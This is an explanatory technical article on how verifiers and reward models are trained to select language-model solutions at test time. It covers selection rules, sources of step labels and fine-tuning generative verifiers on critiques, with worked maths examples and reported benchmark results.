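# Training verifiers for test-time scaling of language models

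## What verifiers do at test time and how their training differs

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a large language model's candidate solution is correct without seeing the reference answer. Verifiers are part of test-time scaling, a family of methods that use more computation when a model answers a question and leave the model's weights unchanged. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at the same question give different solutions, some right and some wrong. The model that writes these solutions is called the generator, and the verifier has to pick out a correct one.

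The current form of this arrangement dates from 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier for grade-school math problems and used it to choose among many generated solutions. Later work has mostly kept it and changed how the verifier is trained.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the probability that at least one candidate is correct, called coverage, times the probability that the system selects a correct candidate when one exists. Coverage grows steadily with the number of samples, but the probability of selecting a correct one may not. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98%, while choosing the model's most common answer gives about 43% accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) attributes this gap to problems on which perhaps one sample in a hundred is correct, so a selector has to find a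 correct solution among many wrong ones.

### Choosing a finished solution

The simplest selector needs no verifier. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, groups the solutions by final answer and returns the answer with the most solutions behind it. Best-of-N ignores the grouping: the verifier gives each of N solutions $s_i$ a score $r(s_i)$, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Verifier-weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores behind each answer $a$:

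$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r(s_i)$$

Suppose a model generates six solutions to a problem. Three give the answer 12, with verifier scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3; two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7; and one gives 20, with a score of 0.85. Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 20, and weighted voting returns 15.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared these rules with the generator and the verifier held fixed. They drew 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, a single sample was right 51.9% of the time and majority voting 66.6%. Selecting by verifier score alone (best-of-N) was less accurate than majority voting, at 60.8%, while using the scores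 to weight the vote was slightly more accurate, at 68.8%. A fourth rule, pessimistic verification, reached 69.1%. It takes the mean score behind each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few solutions.

Voting works only when different samples can give the same answer, as they can with numbers. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so for code the choice is usually between best-of-N and a plain accept-or-reject check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes a ranker, which compares candidates with each other, from an accept-or-reject verifier, which checks each candidate against a standard of correctness and lets the system keep sampling until one passes.

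### Steering a solution while it is being written

A verifier that can score an unfinished solution can also guide the search for a complete one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) describes step-level beam search, which holds B partial solutions, generates B possible next steps for each, scores the resulting B² extensions, keeps the best B, and repeats until the solutions are complete. With B = 7, accuracy rose by a relative 11.4% on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K and 17.9% on MATH, compared with always taking the generator's most likely token.

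Agents acting in an environment often cannot explore multiple futures in this way, because they cannot predict what an action will do. They can instead sample several actions and take the one the verifier scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that the success rate on TauBench, a benchmark of agent tasks, rose from 48.7% to 55.7% as the number of actions sampled per step increased from one to nine.

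### What a verifier judges and what it returns

An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), judges a solution as a whole, while a process verifier, or process reward model (PRM), judges each step. Ranking complete solutions with a process verifier requires combining its step scores into one number. A common choice is the lowest score, on the reasoning that a solution is only as sound as its "weakest link" (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

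The form of the judgement is a separate matter. A discriminative verifier returns only a score, which a small classification head computes from the language model's internal representation of the text. A generative verifier returns text. It may write a critique, which examines the solution, and then a verdict such as Yes or No. Many generative verifiers yield a number too: Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual formula, which compares the model's scores for the two verdict tokens:

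$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

$q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the raw scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next token. Either kind of verifier can therefore work in best-of-N or weighted voting, though the one that writes a critique takes far more compute to run.

### Why errors put a ceiling on the gain

Suppose 30% of a generator's candidates for a problem are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 candidates, the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 incorrect ones, so 66% of the accepted candidates are correct. With 1,000 candidates, it accepts 270 correct and 140 incorrect ones, which is the same share.

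Iyengar's formula covers any number of samples. Let $p$ be the share of right candidates, $\tau$ the rate at which the verifier accepts right ones and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Write $a = \tau p$ and $s = a + f(1-p)$. If the system submits a random accepted candidate, and fails when there is none, its chance of success after N samples is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

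As N grows, the bracketed term approaches one, leaving $a/s$, the precision of acceptance. This precision is 66% in the example and rises to 89% if false acceptances fall from 20% to 5%.

| Samples | At least one candidate is right | Success, 20% false acceptances | Success, 5% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% | 89% |

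With a single sample, the verifier slightly lowers accuracy because it sometimes rejects the only candidate when that candidate is right. Drawing more samples corrects this kind of error but not false acceptances. If the verifier accepted every right candidate but still accepted 20% of wrong ones, the accuracy ceiling would rise only from 66% to 68%.

The ceiling also drops on harder problems. With 5% of candidates right instead of 30%, the same two verifiers reach 19% and 49%. *Mining or Synthesis? (2026)* found this pattern in practice when human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. If a wrong submission also does harm, as a hidden bug does, stopping early can be better. Stroebl and colleagues used the limited unit tests of two programming benchmarks as verifiers and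 found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free.

Stroebl and colleagues and Iyengar use "false positive" differently, so their findings about strong generators can seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and found it was larger when the generator was weak. Iyengar instead measured how many wrong programs pass, and found that the rate was higher for strong generators, at 31% for GPT-4o compared with 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B on HumanEval, a benchmark both studies used. These findings can both hold because a strong generator writes fewer wrong programs. Iyengar's result is the more troublesome one for training a verifier, because an error rate measured on one generator may not hold for its successor.

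This arithmetic assumes that candidates are independent draws and that every problem is equally hard, and neither assumption holds in the data. On MATH, a single sample from Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten samples would include a right answer for 96% of them. With Iyengar's measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because 44 of the 128 problems almost never yield a right answer. Repeated judging doesn't reliably remove a verifier's mistakes either. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges on a 500-problem subset of MATH and found that at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the errors overlapped less, and nine calls helped by 4.8 points at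 64 samples.

Best-of-N has its own version of the problem, since only the top score counts. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with right answers higher on average (mean $\mu_c$ against $\mu_w$) but wrong answers more spread out (standard deviation $\sigma_w$ against $\sigma_c$). Accuracy then rises at first, because the averages decide small contests, and later falls towards zero, because the extremes decide large ones. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

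$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

With means one unit apart and standard deviations that differ by 0.4, that is about 23 samples. A verifier can thus do well on randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong solutions and still fail at large N. Training has to teach the verifier to give low scores to the most convincing wrong solutions, which are also the least likely to appear in a small training set.

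### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model more likely to produce target texts. For a generative verifier, the target might be a critique that ends in the right verdict, or the verdict alone. The developer must have the target texts before training starts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred over the other. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. It doesn't need a separately trained reward model.

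Reinforcement learning (RL) samples outputs from the model, scores them with a reward, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, an algorithm common in this field, compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs sampled from the same prompt. Training a verifier this way requires no example critiques, as long as a rule can check whether its verdict is correct.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners (2026)* describes how the training of language-model verifiers moved over time from SFT to DPO, and then to RL with rewards that a program can check.

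### A taxonomy of 42 papers

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to sort these methods. It places 42 papers in five categories, one of which has three branches, and for most of them states the hypothesis behind the training.

| Category | Papers | Hypothesis or rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 2 | Hand-written rules for a domain give more deterministic outcomes |
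| Discriminative | 10 | No hypothesis listed; suits tasks where correctness shows in observable outputs |
| Generative, SFT | 5 | Critiques draw on what a language model already does well; several perspectives and a measure of uncertainty make checking more robust |
| Generative, self-verification | 4 | A model that learns to check its own work, from synthetic data, feedback or tools, can improve itself repeatedly |
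| Generative, RL | 6 | Preference data align the verifier better with preferred responses; training it alongside the generator beats holding the generator fixed |
| Reasoning | 8 | A reasoning model trained both to critique and to predict correctness makes an effective judge; RL explores more than imitation does |
| Symbolic | 7 | Programs, logic and labels from formal tools make verification more structured and accurate |

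The hypotheses are a useful record of what each group of researchers expected. The heuristic row suggests why the field moved on. Rules take time to write, and a rule that compares strings will treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. But the categories overlap, which makes it hard to use them to classify a new method.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is in the RL branch of the generative category, and the table marks it as a process verifier. It samples whole solutions, labels each by its final answer or by test cases, pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones for the same problem, and trains the verifier on these pairs with DPO. At test time, the verifier scores a candidate solution by the probability it assigns to the solution's text. It writes no critique and judges no individual step. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), in the same branch, also uses DPO,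 but trains its model to write reasoning about which answer is better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* supports the RL label by showing that DPO's loss follows from the same equations as some RL methods. But DPO and GRPO still require different work from a developer: DPO needs collected pairs, while GRPO needs a reward that can score new outputs as they appear.

The label "reasoning" describes the model that a verifier's training starts from. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and it can be trained further with any objective. The eight entries include DyVe, trained by SFT, and FlexiVe, trained with GRPO. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) trains one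 model as both generator and verifier. The last entry, OREO, comes from the offline-RL paper that supplied the beam search above. It fits a value function, which returns a number predicting future reward from a partial solution. Its base models for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, are not reasoning models in this sense.

The symbolic category mixes tools used to make training data with tools used at test time. FOVER uses Z3, a solver for logical constraints, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, to label the steps of generated solutions, then trains a neural process verifier on the labels. That verifier can still make mistakes, as any neural network can, however good its labels are. Zheng and colleagues discuss FOVER under data generation, which seems to fit it better. SymbCoT translates a solution into first-order logic at test time, but a language model then carries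 out the deductions, so they are not formally guaranteed to be correct.

### Three questions for placing a method

Problems arise when a single column of categories combines the kind of supervision, the source of the data and the form of the output. Asking about each one separately avoids most of these problems. V and colleagues come close to doing this in their own text, which lists the three as separate dimensions.

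Training labels can come from people who mark solutions or steps, from a program that compares final answers, runs tests or checks a proof, or from another model's estimates. Errors in the labels affect every later stage.

Training objectives for verifiers differ in what they reward. An objective may reward matching a target text, ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one, reaching the correct verdict, or predicting later success. Training does not directly correct anything the objective leaves out. For example, an objective that scores only the verdict does not directly train the verifier to write accurate critiques.

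A verifier may output a number or text, for the whole solution or for each step, or a program that another system can run. The type of output largely determines how much compute each check takes, and it determines whether the verifier can guide a search.

| Method | Source of labels | What the objective rewards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and colleagues | Program compares final answers | Right solution scores above wrong one | Number for the whole solution |
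| V-STaR | Final answers or test cases | Right solution gains probability over wrong one | Probability of the solution's text, used as a score |
| J1 | Prompts turned into judging tasks with a checkable result | Correct judgement, through RL | Written thinking, then a judgement |
| FOVER | Z3 and Isabelle check each step | Agreement with the step labels | Judgement on each step |
| OREO | Reward for the final result | Accurate prediction of future reward | Number for a partial solution |

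The first two rows show why the questions are worth asking separately. V-STaR and the verifier of Montgomery and colleagues both learn from solutions that a program has marked right or wrong. Both minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $r^+$ the score of a right solution and $r^-$ that of a wrong one (Montgomery and colleagues add a small term that keeps scores near zero). Yet the survey's categories make V-STaR generative and RL-based, and the other verifier discriminative. The two differ in how they compute the score. The verifier of Montgomery and colleagues uses a small added head, while V-STaR takes the ratio of the solution's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant.

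## Correctness labels and classifier verifiers

Every way of training a verifier starts from solutions already labeled correct or incorrect. A developer can use the labels to decide which written critiques a model should imitate, which of two solutions it should prefer, or which verdicts to reward. The simplest use is to train a classifier to predict the labels.

### Labels from final answers

Later work followed the approach of Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, stopping after two passes over the data because further training made its solutions too similar to one another. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, which produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without further human work.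 With 6-billion-parameter models, picking the solution that the verifier scored highest out of 100 slightly beat a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

Labeling solutions by their final answers also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, so a process verifier needs labels that mark the faulty steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, checked a sample of solutions with correct answers by hand and found that the share with a faulty step grew as the problems got harder.

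### Step labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label solutions step by step. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked each step they reviewed as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. For about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

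The researchers chose most of these solutions deliberately rather than at random. In each of ten rounds, they scored new solutions with their current best verifier and sent the labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Each of these solutions contains at least one mistake that the verifier missed, and such solutions cause the most errors in best-of-N, which selects the solution with the highest score. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, though 73% of the individual steps are right.

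To measure the benefit of this selection (a form of active learning), Lightman and colleagues ran a cheaper simulation in which their large verifier replaced the human labellers. Selecting convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. When they also retrained the selecting verifier during the process, the process became unstable, and they could not explain why.

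The same simulation gives the cleanest evidence that step labels help. The researchers trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large verifier's marks on each step, its judgement of the whole solution, and an answer match. The verifiers trained on step labels were best at selecting from 500 candidates at every dataset size. Training on the large verifier's whole-solution judgements also worked noticeably better than training on answer matches, presumably because the large verifier rejects solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

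### Step labels from continuations

Human marking costs too much to repeat for every new generator. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labeller with more sampling. A model called the completer starts from a given step and finishes the solution $N$ times. If $k$ of the continuations reach the known answer, the step gets one of two Monte Carlo labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0\end{cases}$$

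Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, 5 of the pens are broken, and the question is how many work. A solution begins "12 × 8 = 86". Five of eight continuations use the 86 and answer 81. The other three recompute the product, get 96, and correctly answer 91. The soft label is 3/8, and the hard label is "correct", although the step is wrong. A correct step in a harder problem would get the same two labels if five of its eight continuations made mistakes later.

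Drawing more continuations doesn't fix this. If each one has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the hard label is "correct" with probability $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. More continuations therefore improve the labels of good steps in hard problems but worsen those of bad steps that the completer sometimes repairs.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on 160 GSM8K steps that they marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations and less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks as continuations were added, but verifiers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

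The 86% figure comes from easy problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human annotations in PRM800K's test data and found that they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer. Using a larger completer helped little. A general 32-billion-parameter model reached 63% agreement, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 67%.

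*Math-Shepherd*'s labels were still good enough to train a useful process verifier. The verifier chose among 256 solutions per problem from a Llama-2-70B generator and picked a correct one for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for majority voting.

Some positive labels are more reliable than others. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the success rate from each step with a Beta distribution, and shows that steps marked correct on few successes have the noisiest labels. A hard label marks a step correct whether one or all of eight attempts from it succeed, but if all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the expected rate is 20% in the first case and 90% in the second.

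### Step labels from another model

An outcome verifier can also produce step labels. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, a method that V and colleagues list as AutoCV, train one to predict from any partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They then track how its confidence $f$ changes as each step arrives:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{f(s_{1:t+1}) - f(s_{1:t})}{f(s_{1:t})}$$

If confidence falls by half or more, the new step and every step after it are labeled wrong. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is a relative change of −0.625, so the step is labeled wrong, while a fall to 0.5 is a change of −0.375, so the step stays labeled correct.

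This labelling method takes one pass over the solution and no extra sampling. It processes an average of 127 tokens per GSM8K solution, compared with 2,808 for the sampling approach, and 273 per MATH solution, compared with 21,626. In a test limited to arithmetic errors, the method found 90% of the errors, and 85% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

The gains in selection were modest. When the verifier chose among five Mixtral solutions to each GSM8K problem, accuracy rose from 74.9% with the outcome verifier to 76.0% after further training on the step labels. Adding 7,000 problems with no known answers, which the sampling approach cannot use, raised it to 78.2%. But the step labels can only be as good as the outcome verifier that produces them, and its confidence may drop because a step is unusual, even if the step is correct.

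The other option is to ask a stronger model to judge each step. The labels then depend heavily on the instructions it is given. The rubric for *VersaPRM* (2025), a process verifier for many subjects, defines a good step as correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful. A step that takes extensive effort to check counts as bad, even if it is true, so these labels partly measure how easy a step is to check.

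Agreement also varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions. The researchers labeled 50 runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. In a separate audit with a frontier model, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps. The low agreement on reasoning steps matters less here than it would in mathematics, because they made up only 10% of the audit.

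Formal provers and repeated runs of a checking model can supply step labels too.

### Training the classifier

Let $r$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that a discriminative verifier gives a solution. For a whole solution with label $y$, the usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} = -\left[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\right]$$

If the solution is right, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. For a process verifier, the same expression is summed over the $T$ steps, each with its own label and score:

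$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{process}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right]$$

Cobbe and colleagues used squared error, $(r-y)^2$, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. They also trained the verifier to predict the whole solution's label after every token. This is a noisier task than scoring once at the end, but the resulting verifier was more accurate and overfitted less.

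Under either loss, the best possible score for an input is the average label of inputs like it. A soft label of 0.375 therefore pulls the score towards 0.375, while a hard label of 1 pulls it towards 1. Zhang and colleagues leave out the steps after the first wrong one because it's unclear what "correct" would mean for those steps.

Besides taking the lowest step score, a developer can rank complete solutions by the product of the scores. If each score is the chance that its step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that every step is right. The two methods can rank solutions differently. A solution with six steps at 0.9 has a product of 0.53 and a minimum of 0.9, while one with two steps at 0.95 and 0.6 has a product of 0.57 and a minimum of 0.6. The product favours short solutions because each extra step scored below 1 lowers it. Lightman and colleagues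 found little difference between the methods when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, with an accuracy of 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum. A developer can also rank solutions by the mean score or the score of the last step.

This classifier is the baseline that more elaborate verifiers have to outperform. It scores every step in one pass through the model, so the compute it needs depends only on the length of the problem and solution. A verifier that writes critiques needs more compute and has to be accurate enough to justify it.

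The classifier gives a score without explaining it. A low score may show where a solution went wrong, but a reader can't tell whether it was caused by an arithmetic error or unfamiliar wording. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier also began to fall beyond 400 candidates, as the search produced wrong solutions that it scored highly.

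### How Monte Carlo labels compare

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first tried training a process verifier on Monte Carlo labels and found the results disappointing. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on three sets of labels. Two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one labeled by Monte Carlo estimation and the other by a 72-billion-parameter model. The third was PRM800K, with 264,000 samples.

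When choosing among eight solutions, the verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels had an average accuracy of 65.9% over seven benchmarks, slightly higher than those trained on the stronger model's labels (65.3%) or human labels (64.9%). Majority voting was more accurate than all three, at 66.2%.

The order reversed on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which the verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. Training on human labels gave an F1 of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the stronger model's labels and 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels.

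Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to Monte Carlo labels measuring the chance of future success rather than whether the current step is right. Best-of-N evaluation does not expose the difference because it counts only final answers. It does not penalise a verifier for accepting bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, and it may penalise a stricter one for rejecting it. In four published process verifiers, including a *Math-Shepherd* model, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were behaving much like outcome verifiers. For verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score also worked better than the product or minimum of the step scores, as expected if each score is already a forecast for the whole solution.

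The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the stronger model's labels is fairer because both were applied to the same solutions. PRM800K differs in its problems, its generator and how its solutions were chosen, so its lead can't be attributed to human marking alone. Those differences may also explain why Wang and colleagues had found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K on MATH. They measured best-of-N, used four times as much data, and took solutions from models closer to the ones they tested.

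Zhang and colleagues filtered out noisy labels by keeping a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the stronger model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a verifier trained on it scored as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set labeled by the stronger model. Hard and soft labels had performed alike on 3 million noisy samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. The final 7-billion-parameter verifier beat majority voting by 1.4 points on average.

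They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation before marking a step correct. Every increase in this threshold made the verifier worse, even though a higher threshold should reject some wrong steps that a continuation later repaired. A likely reason is that a higher threshold also marks many good steps in hard problems as incorrect.

### Repairing the labels

Later work has tried to reject mistakes that subsequent steps repair, without also rejecting good steps. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) judges a step by its success rate relative to that of the text before it, so steps are not marked wrong just because the problem is hard. A first step has no useful earlier text for comparison, so it needs a success rate of at least 0.5, which the pen example would not reach. The researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46.

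Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If it does, they count that continuation as a failure for the step. With one 7-billion-parameter completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to as much as 71%. They then train a verifier, replace any label that differs sharply from the verifier's score with that score, and train again.

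The first stage raised ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the second raised it to 57.4. The second stage assumes that few labels are still wrong, but the filtered labels disagreed with human marks on roughly three steps in ten. F1 improved anyway, though a verifier that corrects its own training data could just as easily reinforce its mistakes. The benefit for selecting answers was smaller than the F1 scores suggest. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but majority voting already gave 75.8%.

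*SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes the noise mainly to the completer's limitations, and cleans the labels automatically. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use no step labels. Their verifier writes out its checking, marks each step and gives a verdict, but training rewards only the verdict. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels reached an F1 of 77.7 on ProcessBench. On the same base model, *SCAN* reached 61.7 and *AutoPSV* 45.3, even though *AutoPSV* used 197,000 training solutions.

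## Supervised fine-tuning on written critiques

Unlike a classifier, a generative verifier can redo a multiplication or reread the question before it gives a verdict. The simplest way to teach it this is supervised fine-tuning on good critiques, which a developer has to produce first.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that much later work builds on. Its models are long out of date, but researchers still use the basic steps. The paper came from a Google DeepMind group, separate from the Alibaba researchers who compared Monte Carlo labels.

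### Producing the critiques

To get labelled solutions, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems. They kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem.

The next step is to have a model check each solution, then keep only the critiques whose verdict matches the label, a form of rejection sampling. Zhang and colleagues warn that such critiques are often poor, because a model that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time. Suppose a model works out the correct verdict for 60 of 100 solutions and guesses on the other 40. About 20 guesses will be right, so a quarter of the 80 critiques that pass the filter contain lucky guesses.

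Their remedy was to show the model that writes the critiques (the teacher) a second solution to the same problem, one that had reached the correct answer. They prompted it to grade the first solution step by step, use the reference solution to find any wrong step, and end with Yes or No. The teacher didn't have to be a stronger model. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques.

Answer matching mislabels some solutions, so the researchers also dropped a solution entirely unless more than half of its critiques agreed with its label.

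In the final training set, the input is the problem and the solution under review, and the target is the critique followed by the verdict. The input excludes the reference solution because none is available at test time. The verifier therefore has to learn to reproduce the teacher's critiques from the problem and solution alone, even though the teacher could also see a correct answer when writing them.

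### The loss and the score

The training loss adds a second task, writing correct solutions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{critiques and verdicts}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

Each $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the negative log-probability of the target text, summed over its tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. For GSM8K, $\lambda$ was 1/4.

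At test time the verifier reads a problem $x$ and a solution $s$, samples a critique $c$, and then gives a probability for "Yes" as the next token. That probability is the score. Since another critique of the same solution might reach a different verdict, the researchers sampled $K$ critiques and averaged:

$$\bar r(x,s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid x, s, c_k)$$

They call this majority voting, although it is a mean of probabilities, and they used $K = 32$ in most experiments.

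One of their examples shows why a single critique isn't enough. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12% instead of 20%. The averaged score was 0.25, about what it would be if 8 of the 32 critiques accepted the answer, so a single critique could easily have accepted it. Averaging helps less when most critiques share a mistake, as Iyengar found with repeated judging on MATH.

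### An error that the classifier missed

In another problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable subscription and takes up streaming. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The solution under review treats $10 as the price of both services together, despite the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8, for a total of $18 and a saving of $42. The two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

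The classifier scored this solution above 0.999. The arithmetic is right for the numbers used, and the text reads like a correct solution. The generative verifier marked the bundle price as wrong, recomputed it as $16, carried the correction through to $34 and answered No. Its score, averaged over the sampled critiques, was 0.0015.

That critique found the actual mistake, but others in the same paper reach the right verdict without doing so. In a problem about two people's ages, the verifier marked the faulty equations as correct and only the conclusion as wrong. It then solved the problem afresh and rejected the solution because the answers differed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the format of the training critiques, which include an "expected answer" from the reference solution. At test time the verifier has to work out the expected answer itself, so it can reject a wrong solution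 without locating the error, but only if it can solve the problem.

In another case, the verifier correctly rejected the claim that √53 equals 9, but gave as its reason that "√53 is a prime number". The number 53 is prime, but its square root isn't a whole number, so the reason is wrong even though best-of-N scores count the rejection as a success.

### Results and ablations

The verifiers were Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the GSM8K critiques. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with a single solution. Choosing among 16 solutions with the 9-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 93.4%. On MATH, which is much harder than anything in the verifier's training data, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

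Any reasonable selector would have produced some of that gain, so the comparison with a classifier is more informative. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the classifier's accuracy with 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions. That figure doesn't count the compute used for checking, so it doesn't show how the two compare at equal compute. With 16 candidates and 32 critiques of each, the verifier writes 512 critiques per problem, while the classifier makes 16 passes and generates no text.

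The researchers also trained a version that answers Yes or No immediately, without a critique. It did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, and it outperformed verifiers trained with DPO. Replacing the classification head with a verdict token therefore made little difference by itself, and most of the improvement came from the critiques and the averaging. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to critique and judge the solutions without further training, did worse than the smaller Gemma verifiers even with 32 attempts at each solution. The Gemma verifiers had learned from critiques that Gemini wrote while it could see a reference solution, which were better than those it could write without one.

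Removing the reference from the teacher's prompt lowered GSM8K accuracy from 91.7% to 87.8% with the 7-billion-parameter verifier. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped substantially, and it helped more than adding solutions to each problem. The researchers suspect that individual critiques contain errors, and that training on several keeps the verifier from fitting the errors in any one.

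Verification improved as the loss weight on correct solutions rose to about 1/4, and got worse beyond that. A model trained on both verification and correct solutions was also more likely to include a correct solution among its samples than one trained on correct solutions alone.

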